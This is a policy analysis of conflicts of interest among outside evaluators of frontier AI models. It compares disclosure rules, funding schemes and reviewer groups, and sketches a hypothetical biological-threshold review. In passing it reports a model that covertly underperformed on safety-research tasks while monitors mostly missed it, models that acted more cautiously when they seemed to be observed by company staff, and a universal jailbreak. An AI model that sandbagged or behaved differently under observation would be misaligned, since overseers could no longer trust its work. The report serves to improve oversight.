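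Under METR's policy, a tie counts as a conflict if a reasonable person who knew the details would trust the assessment materially less. The test is broad enough to cover a sister's shares or a donor's investments as well as a reviewer's own salary. But METR itself judges what a reasonable person would think, and people who share an office with developers' employees may find such ties more ordinary than an outsider would.

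Transluce's policy is firmer. It bars anyone who works for a developer, or has a significant financial interest in one, from evaluating that developer's systems. The policy applies to board members and some contractors as well as employees, and its definition of a developer includes the OpenAI Foundation. It gives no figure for "significant". A Transluce employee who joined the foundation's board would presumably have to withdraw from evaluating OpenAI's models. If the employee's spouse joined instead, withdrawal would be automatic only if the seat gave the household a significant financial interest.

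The table sets AEF-1's provisions, as Bak-Coleman quotes and describes them, beside Transluce's.

| Tie | AEF-1 | Transluce's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in the developer | Covers direct equity, including a spouse's or dependant's | Withdrawal if the interest is significant, including a spouse's or dependant's |
| Past employment | No specific question | Staff report potential conflicts; no automatic withdrawal |
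| Job talks | No specific question | Staff report potential conflicts; no automatic withdrawal |
| A competitor's money | Disclosure of a competitor's equity stake, but no ban on a competitor's control | Disclosure of funding from immediate competitors and their employees |
| Donors' stakes in developers | No specific question | Yearly share of revenue from developers and their employees; no rule on other investors |

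Article 68 of the EU's AI Act sets up a scientific panel to advise the regulator. Its members must be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, and each must publish a declaration of interests. This rule is stricter than AEF-1 about ties to competitors, because a tie to any provider can count against a member, whichever company's model the panel is discussing.

The panel's rules don't cover the evaluators that developers hire. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, an October 2026 report on a July workshop, describes a scoring system that the EU's AI Office is developing for them. The office would score evaluators on their qualifications and on their freedom from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. Scores can distinguish an evaluator that accepts some free tokens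 from one that gets 90% of its income from a single developer, while a pass-or-fail rule might treat them alike. But if the office added the two scores together, an evaluator's strong qualifications could make up for its poor independence.

Experts from 19 organisations attended the workshop, and the office had selected participants partly for their experience of evaluating models. Some were therefore probably commenting on a score they would later receive. Participants' suggestions included changes to the criteria for financial and management independence. The system would be hard to design without their advice, since few other people know how evaluators work.

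### Bak-Coleman's case against AEF-1

In a post in late November 2026, Bak-Coleman argued that the Forum's members were too close to the AI industry and its donors to set the terms of independence. People involved in the project responded by pointing to AEF-1. Bak-Coleman criticized that standard in a second post on 3 December.

It opens with a story about a man called Andy, who co-founds an AI company with his father's money. Andy gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and starts an evaluator that his father's charity pays for. While he is evaluating his old company, his sister offers him a job there at four times his salary, and he worries that he would lose both the job and any future evaluations if his report were harsh. According to Bak-Coleman, no specific question on AEF-1's checklist would catch any of this.

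But AEF-1's general duty to disclose relevant conflicts would cover nearly all of it. The dispute is about how much specific questions add. METR disclosed its reviewer's job talks with Anthropic although the checklist had no question about them, so the general duty can be enough for a candid evaluator. Specific questions matter more when an evaluator is careless or would rather not mention something, because a false "No" is harder to defend than an omission, which the evaluator can explain as a difference of opinion about what was relevant.

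The criticism is strongest on past employment, since the checklist asks only about current jobs. Journals have long asked about past interests to avoid this problem. *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, counts interests from the 48 months before an author submits a paper. The disclosure form that many medical journals use goes back 36 months. Bak-Coleman complains that AEF-1 runs to about 19 pages without engaging with the large literature on conflicts of interest, whereas the medical editors' policy takes about one page.

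A look-back period for disclosure doesn't stop an evaluator from using any of its staff. Under a 48-month rule, Joe Benton, who left Anthropic for METR, would have to declare his old job in any evaluation of Anthropic until the end of August 2030, but he could still do the work. AEF-1 should probably add such a rule.

Bak-Coleman is only partly right about competitors. AEF-1 bars developers from controlling their own evaluators but doesn't expressly bar rivals from doing so, so OpenAI could in theory control an evaluator that assesses Anthropic. However, the evaluator would have to disclose any equity stake that OpenAI held in it. Bak-Coleman's real example is Goodfire, which OpenAI hired after Anthropic had invested in it, but Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. The Forum has gone further since it published the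 standard. It said in its September 2026 letter that embedded evaluators should not be "owned or governed by frontier AI companies", which naturally includes rivals, though a minority investment probably wouldn't count as ownership.

Bak-Coleman contrasts AEF-1 with the rules that the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology use for their treatment guidelines. Under those rules, an expert with ties to a company that makes a competing drug or device can join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations. An evaluator could copy this by letting a reviewer with shares in a rival developer look for flaws in the evidence, while colleagues without such shares decide the verdict.

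AEF-1's treatment of family is also narrow, because a sibling or friend can create as strong a conflict as a spouse. Broader rules are workable. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had its grant staff declare even close friends and mentors, though to its legal team and not to the public. AI evaluators could do the same and publish only the conflicts that mattered, which would protect the privacy of friends who never agreed to appear in a report.

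Bak-Coleman also complains that AEF-1 can't address an evaluator's fear of losing future access. That is true, but no disclosure rule could fix the problem. Every evaluator that hopes to return has this conflict, so readers learn nothing new when one declares it.

The gap on donors is harder to close, because an evaluator may not know what its donors own, especially if the money comes through a pooled fund. It could at least ask anyone who supplies more than, say, 5% of its income to declare any stake in a developer. Transluce's figures have a smaller gap of the same kind. They count a donor as a developer's employee only if the person had the job when they gave the money, so the total would leave out someone who left Anthropic with a fortune in shares and donated a few days later.

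The Forum's letter describes its list of conditions as incomplete and AEF-1 as an early example, and its signatories expect that making embedded evaluation meaningful will take far more work. Adding questions about recent jobs, talks about possible jobs, siblings and major donors would be a small part of that work.

### What a strict rule would cost

Excluding experts with conflicts reduces the number available much more than requiring them to disclose those conflicts. Suppose 200 people are competent to dispute a developer's claims, and 120 of them work for developers. Excluding those 120 leaves 80. Another 30 own shares in a developer or left one recently, and excluding them leaves 50. A further 30 work at organisations whose donors have stakes in a developer, and excluding them leaves 20. Excluding the 8 of those who receive money from a developer leaves 12, or three for each of four areas: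 biological weapons, cyberattacks, misalignment and automated AI research.

If the six companies that signed the White House accord each wanted one reviewer per area at the same time, they would need 24 people. The available reviewers also probably wouldn't be split evenly between the areas, because biology and cybersecurity have many more outside specialists. A strict rule might leave eight reviewers for those two areas and four for the others, or none for automated AI research. The remaining reviewers would probably know less about how developers work, because the rule would exclude everyone who recently worked at one.

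Some of these exclusions do much more good per expert lost than others. Barring people who receive a developer's money excludes 8 reviewers and removes a direct interest. Barring people because of their donors' investments excludes 30 and removes an interest that is indirect and probably small for any one evaluator. If people only had to disclose their donors' stakes, the pool would be 42 rather than 12, as long as developers weren't also paying any of the 30.

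Recusal can also be narrower than disqualification, with experts withdrawing only from reviews of the company they have a tie to. Suppose the 30 people with shares or recent jobs divide evenly among five developers. Each review would then lose 6 of them. The other 24 have a tie to a rival, so under the cardiologists' rule they could take part without voting. With both changes, 42 people could vote on a given review and another 24 could help find its mistakes.

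Under Open Philanthropy's policy, what a conflicted grant officer had to do depended partly on "the availability of reasonable alternative reviewers". This is sensible for a grantmaker, but if AI evaluators adopted the same rule, it would be most lenient where independent experts are scarcest. Those areas are misalignment and automated research, where the evidence also leaves the most room for judgement. An evaluator that keeps a conflicted reviewer for lack of an alternative should therefore add another safeguard, such as having a second team check the conclusion.

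### Pooled money and neutral assignment

A pooled fund can make an evaluator less dependent on one developer's goodwill. Under a proposal published in Tech Policy Press, developers would pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, and the Frontier Model Forum would collect the first money from its founding members.

Suppose five developers each put $20 million a year into such a fund, and it pays ten evaluators $10 million each. One evaluator writes a harsh report about one of the developers, which then leaves the fund. If the fund spreads the loss evenly, every evaluator loses $2 million, a fifth of its income. The fund greatly helps an evaluator that would otherwise have relied on that developer alone, because it would have lost everything. But an evaluator with five equal clients would have lost a fifth of its income anyway. With the fund, the nine other evaluators lose money too, and they may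 press their colleague to write less harshly in future.

A fund that developers can leave also does nothing about the interests they share, such as lenient readings of capability thresholds. A compulsory levy would stop developers from leaving, and public money would remove their influence over the budget. Either would reduce evaluators' need for donors who own shares in a developer, but reviewers could still own shares themselves, have friends at a developer or hope to work for one. Public funding would also expose evaluators to pressure from politicians.

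The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit AI auditors, pool fees from developers that opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit. Garcia and Siegel Singh compare it to financial auditing in the United States, where an independent board with government oversight accredits the firms that audit public companies. They also want the fees to help new audit firms enter the market, which could eventually ease the shortage of reviewers.

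Neutral assignment stops a developer from choosing a lenient auditor, and it gives auditors much less reason to please the developer, since doing so can't win them the next job. It was one of the changes that together made Gujarat's pollution auditors more truthful. It works best with a large pool. If an area has only three qualified reviewers, each will get the same developer about a third of the time, and a reviewer who would like to work for that developer still has a reason to be agreeable.

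The opt-in fee is the weakest part of the plan, since a developer with something to hide has little reason to opt in unless customers, insurers or regulators reward it. The government could also be a source of bias. Garcia and Siegel Singh argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent and more open to partisan influence, so they want private auditors to do the testing under government oversight. This arrangement would make it harder for an administration to dictate results, but it could still influence who gets accredited.

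### Guarantees against retaliation

The AI Evaluator Forum's letter calls for evaluators to have secure funding. A developer could provide this by committing several years of funding in advance and giving up the right to cancel over a report's findings. The evaluator would then face little financial risk until the contract came up for renewal.

The AI Evaluator Forum also thinks an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the developer. Accenture is a major customer of Anthropic, so it would find this condition difficult to meet, and guaranteed fees wouldn't remove that conflict.

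Guaranteed fees wouldn't help METR much either, because it depends on Anthropic for access, not for fees. The Forum's letter calls for general protection from retaliation but names only two safeguards, which concern lawsuits and funding. Guaranteed access for a fixed term, such as two years, would probably do more for METR's independence than another $10 million, though METR would still want Anthropic to renew it.

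*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would require frontier developers to assess their risks, undergo outside testing and have evaluators inside the company. The legislation would also let the government block risky training. Under such a law, a developer could no longer respond to a harsh report by ending outside review. But if it could still choose the evaluator, it could replace a strict one with a lenient one, so a neutral party would also need to assign evaluators.

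When Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators in September, he cited the precedent of banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's employees. Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. That fairly describes the voluntary arrangement, whereas a bank can't dismiss its regulator. Amodei's November proposals would remove some of this difference. That they come from the head of a company that would be subject to them may reassure people who doubt that developers would accept such rules, but it also gives lawmakers a reason to get the details from somebody else.

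### Selling shares and waiting

Selling their shares ends a reviewer's direct financial interest in a company and lets them keep reviewing it. They may still feel loyal to old colleagues or want to avoid hurting friends who own shares. If a lock-up prevents an immediate sale, the reviewer could commit to selling on the first permitted day. They would still benefit from a high share price until then, so ideally they should not publish a verdict on the company before selling.

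Rules about selling holdings don't need to cover diversified funds, which Transluce's definition of direct equity leaves out. Someone with $500,000 in an index fund that holds 2% of its money in one developer has $10,000 invested in that developer. If a harsh report cut the developer's share price by 5%, that person would lose $500.

Cooling-off periods address conflicts from employment. A company's former employee might have to wait a year before reviewing it, which would give them time to sell shares and let their loyalties fade. But their knowledge would also become outdated during that year, and up-to-date knowledge is the main reason to recruit former insiders. It might be better to let them start by reviewing other developers' models, under the restrictions that apply to people with ties to a rival.

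A waiting period between reviewing a developer and joining it seems a better trade-off. It makes a job a slower and less certain reward for a mild report, without losing anyone's current expertise. The developer could still hint at a job in a year, and some people may avoid evaluation work if it delays a later move to a developer. Evaluation organizations in California also can't easily impose a waiting period on their own staff, because the state voids most non-compete terms. The requirement would probably have to come from a law or from a developer's public promise not to hire its recent reviewers.

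### Reviewers with opposing biases

Pairing reviewers with opposing biases is meant to stop a conflict from deciding the result unnoticed, though the conflicts remain. It can also use experts whom a strict rule would exclude. The Forum's letter calls for a version of this, in which developers embed several evaluation organisations with differing viewpoints and encourage them to explain where their conclusions differ.

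Suppose one reviewer thinks fears about AI are exaggerated and puts the chance that a model has crossed a biological weapons threshold at 10%, while another expects catastrophe and puts it at 70%. Finding out why they disagree is more useful than averaging their estimates. The average, 40%, would be nearly useless because it would depend on which reviewers were chosen. They may accept the same test scores and disagree only about whether the model refused questions it could have answered. The developer can then supply a version that doesn't refuse, and the new scores should bring the two estimates closer.

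The reviewers should write down their estimates before they talk, or the more senior one may persuade the other. A reviewer with no ties could then judge only the points still in dispute. This is much less work than a whole review, so it makes better use of the 12 people who pass the strict rule. Reviewers who know they represent one side may exaggerate for it, as the forensic experts seem to have done.

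Pairing reviewers fails when both have the same bias. An Anthropic shareholder and an OpenAI shareholder may well disagree about which company is safer, but both would lose money if regulators began to interpret capability thresholds more strictly. They are therefore a poor pair for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold.

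## Who could credibly serve as an adversarial reviewer

No group of outsiders combines competence, access, independence and willingness to publish. Biology and security specialists come closest, but only for claims about weapons and hacking. For misalignment and automated AI research, every group lacks something important, so a credible review probably needs members from several groups.

### Former employees and nonprofit evaluators

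Miles Brundage led OpenAI's policy research and AGI readiness teams and now runs AVERI, which launched in January 2026 and promotes outside audits of frontier developers. AVERI's founding paper, as described in MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), defines four levels of assurance and argues that credible audits depend on deep, secure access to non-public information.

Former employees can challenge a developer with authority because they know what the public documents leave out. But their access ends the day they leave, their knowledge quickly goes out of date, and a confidentiality agreement may stop them from publishing the most useful parts. Joining an evaluator solves the access problem, as it did for Joe Benton, who left Anthropic for METR and is probably the best example of what former insiders can offer. Bak-Coleman, a critic of such moves, wants evaluators to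 at least disclose them.

AVERI and METR overlap a good deal. AVERI's paper *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists Chris Painter of METR and Rajiv Dattani, who sits on METR's board, among its co-authors. A second opinion from AVERI on METR's work would be less independent than their separate names suggest.

METR has the best record of publishing criticism based on private evidence, and Dario Amodei named it as an example when he committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators. Gyges's objection, that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has, applies to nearly every nonprofit in the field. Chan, an expert quoted in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), said that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". Chan attributed short testing windows and limited access to this.

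A nonprofit can avoid the problem by working without private access. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades developers and criticizes their safety frameworks for having "weak teeth" and sometimes lacking genuinely independent audits. A campaigning group like this can be as harsh as it likes, but it would struggle to find the kind of flaw METR found in Anthropic's staff survey, because finding it took non-public material and many questions.

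Embedding evaluators inside a developer gives them that material, but two academics quoted in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* think it will also compromise the evaluators' independence. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, expects auditors with a badge and a desk to go to Friday drinks and make friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle, called the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture". But Chiodo also says auditors need access to people more than to documents, and auditors who talk to staff for months will probably get to know them. Rotating the embedded team would help, though each new member would have to learn the company's systems from scratch.

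Embedding evaluators in a company may also affect how the model behaves during testing. Transluce found in August 2026 that models tended to answer more cautiously and reason more critically when the user appeared to be an employee of an AI company. The effects were small on average, but an evaluator using a company laptop and account may appear to be an employee.

### Government institutes

*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, makes a good case for government evaluators. A state institute doesn't need a developer's money, can protect secrets, and can use classified information about how attackers work. The paper cites nine case studies of auditing in other industries, in which public bodies tended to be more involved where the risks were high and the information was sensitive. It lists two drawbacks, cost and the risk of crowding out other evaluators.

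The UK's AI Security Institute has shown that a government body can test frontier models competently. For *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), it built a simulated company network without deliberately planting a way in, and ran the models with their cyber safeguards off. Both models compromised the network in every completed run. The institute published this two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra's release and disclosed that a setup error had given the models extra starting access. But the result supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating for the two models, so it doesn't show whether the institute would publicly contradict a developer.

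The institute had less success checking an earlier OpenAI model. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute's experts found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past a model's safeguards on many kinds of request, in six hours. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute couldn't properly test the final version. The public therefore had only OpenAI's word that the safeguards worked, even though a competent government team was willing to check.

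Government institutes also recruit from the companies they test. Geoffrey Irving, a senior figure at the UK institute, once worked at OpenAI, and so did Paul Christiano, who led AI safety at the American institute before joining the board of OpenAI's foundation. The institutes would be much weaker without such people. The UK institute also funds METR, so a regulator shouldn't treat the two as unrelated when they agree.

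Political control of government institutes is a separate worry. Britain's AI Security Institute has described its job as both verifying companies' claims and acting as a "constructive partner" to them. A minister who wants AI companies to invest in Britain may care more about the partnership than the verification. Governments can also change an institute's priorities, and the British government changed "Safety" to "Security" in its institute's name in February 2025.

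In the United States, the government evaluator is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Christina Knight defended its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, in an interview with Lawfare, arguing that the most general models needed more research than companies and universities were doing. According to *US to evaluate upcoming models*, the administration that the center now serves aims to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". In March 2026, Anthropic tried to limit military use of its models. A sceptic could therefore suspect American officials of going easy on the industry but being hard on Anthropic. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* complains that testing happens behind closed doors, which makes either suspicion hard to dispel.

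### University researchers and subject specialists

University researchers are well suited to measuring what people can do with a model. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026), by four researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that safety research relies too much on fixed question sets and expert probing. It calls for more human uplift studies, which compare people with and without a model's help. Social scientists and medical researchers have run controlled trials with human volunteers for decades, and they can do this well without knowing how a developer trains its models.

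A tenured professor can also publish an unwelcome result without losing their salary. But tenure doesn't give them access to unreleased models, and developers support some academic work through grants, fellowships and free model usage. Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, leads Transluce, which received about a third of its 2025 revenue from Anthropic employees' personal holdings. Even a professor who takes no money from developers may want them to hire their students.

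Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, a standard far above what most university groups can meet. That seems too strict for reviewing a single claim. Someone reviewing a biological test needs to know how the company scored it, but not how the company built its data centres.

Subject specialists have done some of the most useful work on individual models. SecureBio told OpenAI that refusals were missing in GPT-6.2 Astra four days after getting access, and OpenAI supplied a corrected variant a week later. SecureBio kept control of its methods and published the problem, but not until two weeks after the model's release.

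OpenAI strongly advocates using specialists. Its *Strengthening safety with external testing* lists three kinds of outside work: independent evaluations, reviews of OpenAI's methods, and probing by subject experts. Vaccaro and colleagues' criticism applies to much of this work, including SecureBio's. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, far above the experts' average, but the score doesn't show how much a novice could achieve with the model's help.

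Specialists have conflicts too. People join a biosecurity organisation because they worry about biological threats, and their organisation may attract more funding if AI makes those threats worse. Specialists also need the developer to supply versions of the model without safeguards. But few of them expect to spend their careers at an AI company, which makes them more independent than most reviewers of misalignment claims.

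Being famous for technical work is a poor substitute for knowing the subject. Curi reports that a former Trump adviser called for the programmer John Carmack to serve as an evaluator. Carmack would certainly understand the software and isn't part of the effective altruism movement, but he founded an AI company in 2022, so he would have an obvious conflict of his own.

### Consultancies and auditors

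Consultancies can hire quickly and are used to working under confidentiality agreements, which is presumably why Anthropic chose Accenture. They will also get work from Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. Starting in January 2028, it will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries.

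A compliance audit checks whether a company did what its rules required. An auditor can establish that a developer ran the promised tests, on the right version of the model, before the release date. But most auditors aren't trained to answer the scientific question of whether those tests could have detected the danger. Cotra thinks talk of "auditing" is premature while the science is so young.

The defence contractor Booz Allen has a security background that would help it test AI-written software or a model's ability to hack. But it evaluates AI systems for clients, and a consultancy usually needs its client's permission to publish. Accenture has a more direct conflict because it has a large contract with Anthropic and uses Anthropic's products. Both firms would be more credible if a regulator hired them.

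### Rival developers

In September 2026 Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese AI companies could review each other's models. Rivals are the most competent reviewers available. Their staff know how a frontier model can fail a test it should pass, and they have the computing power to repeat expensive experiments.

OpenAI and Anthropic tried a limited form of adversarial review in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models and published the results. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help with simulated misuse, and OpenAI found that Claude models often refused to answer factual questions. This shows that rivals will criticise each other in public, but they were testing models already on sale. Reviewing a risk report would require much more sensitive information, and Anthropic would be especially reluctant to show a rival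 the material it redacted from METR's November assessment.

Curi reports that some people think Musk's plan is unlikely because competition is so fierce. Reviews between American and Chinese companies would be harder still, since a serious weapons test needs a version of the model without safeguards, and neither government would want the other country's engineers to have one. (Anyone can already test the Chinese models whose developers publish them for download.)

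Competition should make a rival eager to find faults in another developer's model, but it won't make the rival interpret capability thresholds strictly. Suppose a reviewer from Google persuades everyone that a score of 35% on some test means a model has crossed a threshold and needs stronger safeguards. If Google's own next model is going to score 40%, it will need them too. Developers reviewing each other would therefore probably be harsh about each other's mistakes but lenient about what counts as crossing a threshold.

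AI companies could fund a joint body that doesn't use their engineers. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokerages and gets most of its money from their fees. According to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing such a body by September. It would protect secrets better than direct peer review, but the companies would still share an interest in loose thresholds, so it matters a great deal who appoints its board.

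### Public sceptics

Some experts doubt that AI is as capable or as dangerous as developers and evaluators suggest. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects will spread over decades. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a policy research centre, thinks the industry relies too much on general benchmarks. In *Ex-Googlers are planning AI-human hybrid to prevent rogue models*, about a plan to have people and AI models judge other models together, she points out that medical researchers, by contrast, test a drug for a particular illness, dose and type of patient.

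Applying West's argument would improve most risk reports. A model's high score on virology questions supports a claim about weapons only if someone can explain who would use the answers and what would still stop them from making a weapon. Sceptics are good at asking for that explanation, and few of them worry that criticising a developer will lose them future review work.

Experts who have taken public positions on AI risk have reputations to protect. Someone who has spent years saying that fears about AI weapons are exaggerated will find it embarrassing to report that a model has crossed the threshold, and someone who has predicted catastrophe will find it awkward to report that nothing is wrong. Either is unusually persuasive when their finding contradicts their past statements.

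Sceptics may also leave out tests they find far-fetched. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, recalls that checking whether models would sabotage safety research once looked "silly and paranoid". OpenAI then reported that its model GPT-6 Astra had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. A team of only sceptics would probably not have tested for this.

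### Whether AI systems can relieve the shortage

An AI model that could judge safety arguments as well as an expert would ease the shortage of reviewers. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests a closely related skill, choosing the better of two safety research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the two at least two points apart.

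Claude Fable 5 did best, matching the experts' labels on 60% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for human researchers. All the other models scored within the range that chance could explain. In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, a rerun from that November, Sarah Wang found that two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. With only 92 pairs, guessing could easily produce anything from 40% to 60%, so small differences between models mean little. But months of rapid progress elsewhere had produced no clear improvement on this test.

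The models' mistakes would matter in a real review. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much credit to proposals that answered the prompt's question well, despite instructions not to focus on this. A risk report is written to answer a question persuasively, so a reviewer with that weakness might approve a bad one.

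A commenter on *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models spent enough time or effort to give a considered opinion. The researchers spent roughly ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and the commenter thought the models had no web search. The criticism is fair, and Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer.

The study also raises doubts about human reviewers. Researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time before they discussed the proposals and before the study selected the confident judgements. They came from a fellowship programme and from Constellation, the research centre that METR shares with some developers' staff. A model trained to match their preferences might learn that community's blind spots along with its expertise.

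*TasteVal* (2026) is more encouraging. It compared AI systems with human experts at designing experiments, and Claude Opus 5.5 beat the expert baseline. But when Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. For now, models could help most with large, checkable jobs such as reading every transcript for refusals or recalculating a company's statistics. They could also suggest experiments for a person to choose from.

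Using a developer's own model to review that developer creates a conflict of interest. The company trained the model and can change it, and the model may have tendencies that nobody intended. In OpenAI's tests on matched coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was framed as safety research and about 16% when it was framed as making models more capable. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this. A reviewer who relied on such a model might receive poor work without knowing it.

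A rival's model avoids that conflict, but using it usually means sending one company's confidential evidence to another company's computers. An open-weight model, which anyone can download, can run on the reviewer's own machines. But two of these, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, were among the models that did no better than chance on TASTE. The safest arrangement is probably for reviewers to check with several models and plant some known errors, so that they can stop trusting any model that keeps missing them.

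### A review team for one biological claim

Suppose a developer says its new model falls below its biological weapons threshold. The model answered 18% of 200 laboratory troubleshooting questions correctly, and the company had set the cut-off at 35%. The company's software counts every refusal as a wrong answer. Seven imaginary reviewers examine the claim:

| Reviewer | Main task | Conflict | Likely bias about this model | Likely bias about thresholds |
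|---|---|---|---|---|
| University virologist | Reads the questions and answers | Pandemic research gets more funding when the danger looks greater | Towards danger | Strict |
| Former employee of the developer | Explains the scoring software | Owns unsold shares | Towards safety | Loose |
| Engineer at a rival | Repeats the tests | Employer gains if the launch slips | Towards danger | Loose |
| Nonprofit evaluator | Draws out the model's full ability | Expects an AI catastrophe, but donors own shares and the evaluator needs future access | Unclear | Unclear |
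| Government scientist | Compares the result with classified intelligence | Minister wants the developer to invest; institute needs future access | Towards safety | Loose |
| Auditor from a consultancy | Confirms that the tested and released versions match | Firm wants more work from the developer | Towards safety | Loose |
| Public sceptic | Challenges the step from test score to real harm | Has written that such fears are exaggerated | Towards safety | Loose |

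The former employee points out how the software treats refusals. In the transcripts, the model refused 110 questions and got 36 of the other 90 right, or 40%. The refused questions might have been harder, so the evaluator and the engineer run a version of the model without safeguards on all 200. It gets 76 right, or 38%, which defeats the company's argument based on the cut-off.

The virologist thinks this level of help could get a person with basic training past problems that would otherwise stop them. The sceptic replies that answering questions isn't the same as doing laboratory work. A controlled trial with volunteers and a harmless task might settle the matter, but it would take months, and the developer wants to launch in three weeks.

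They can still agree that, with the corrected score, the company can no longer confidently rule out the danger. Both can sign that statement because it doesn't require the sceptic to accept that the model is dangerous or the virologist to prove it.

Some of the conflicts offset each other. A delayed launch would cost the former employee money and benefit the rival's employer, so each has a reason to check the other's work. The virologist and the sceptic have opposite biases about biological danger. These biases may not be equally strong, and the team still has to settle each dispute on the evidence.

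Other conflicts are shared. Five of the seven have some reason to prefer loose thresholds, including the former employee and the rival, who disagree about almost everything else. A public body, rather than the team, should therefore set the thresholds before anyone sees the model's score.

The evaluator, the government scientist and the auditor also want to be invited back. Under the cardiologists' rule, the rival can look for flaws but not vote, and the former employee's shares should rule out a vote as well. Excluding these two, who have the most obvious financial conflicts, leaves five voters and gives a majority to the three who depend on the developer's goodwill. The auditor needs no vote, because the auditor only has to confirm which version the team tested. That leaves two voters who depend on the developer's goodwill and two who don't, the virologist and the sceptic. Those two should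 each have the right to publish a dissent, because they have the least to lose by using it.

### The groups compared

These ratings are judgements about each group as a whole, and individual members can be much better or worse.

| Group | Example | Competence | Access | Independence | Willingness to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Former employees | Miles Brundage | High, but dates quickly | Ends when they leave | Often weakened by shares and friendships | Limited by confidentiality agreements |
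| Nonprofit evaluators | METR | High, with few staff | Deep in places, but revocable | No cash from developers at METR; social ties and donors' shares remain | Strong record, subject to redactions |
| Government institutes | UK AI Security Institute | High, especially on hacking | Voluntary and sometimes incomplete | No need for developers' money, but political pressure and staff from developers | Depends partly on ministers |
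| University researchers | Vaccaro and colleagues | High for trials with people | Mostly public models | Good, unless developers fund the work | High |
| Biology and security specialists | SecureBio | High within their field | Good for some individual models | Fairly good, though they need the developer's unguarded models | Good |
| Consultancies and auditors | Accenture, Booz Allen | High for procedures, mixed for science | Set by contract | Weak when the developer pays | Usually needs the client's consent |
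| Rival developers | OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 | Highest | Poor for unreleased models | Weak, with a shared interest in loose thresholds | High for a rival's faults |
| Public sceptics | Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor | Varies by subject | Usually little | Good financially, but reputations are at stake | Very high |
| AI systems | Claude Fable 5 | Good for checking, poor so far at judging proposals | Whatever the reviewer supplies | Poor when the developer under review made the model | Decided by the people using them |
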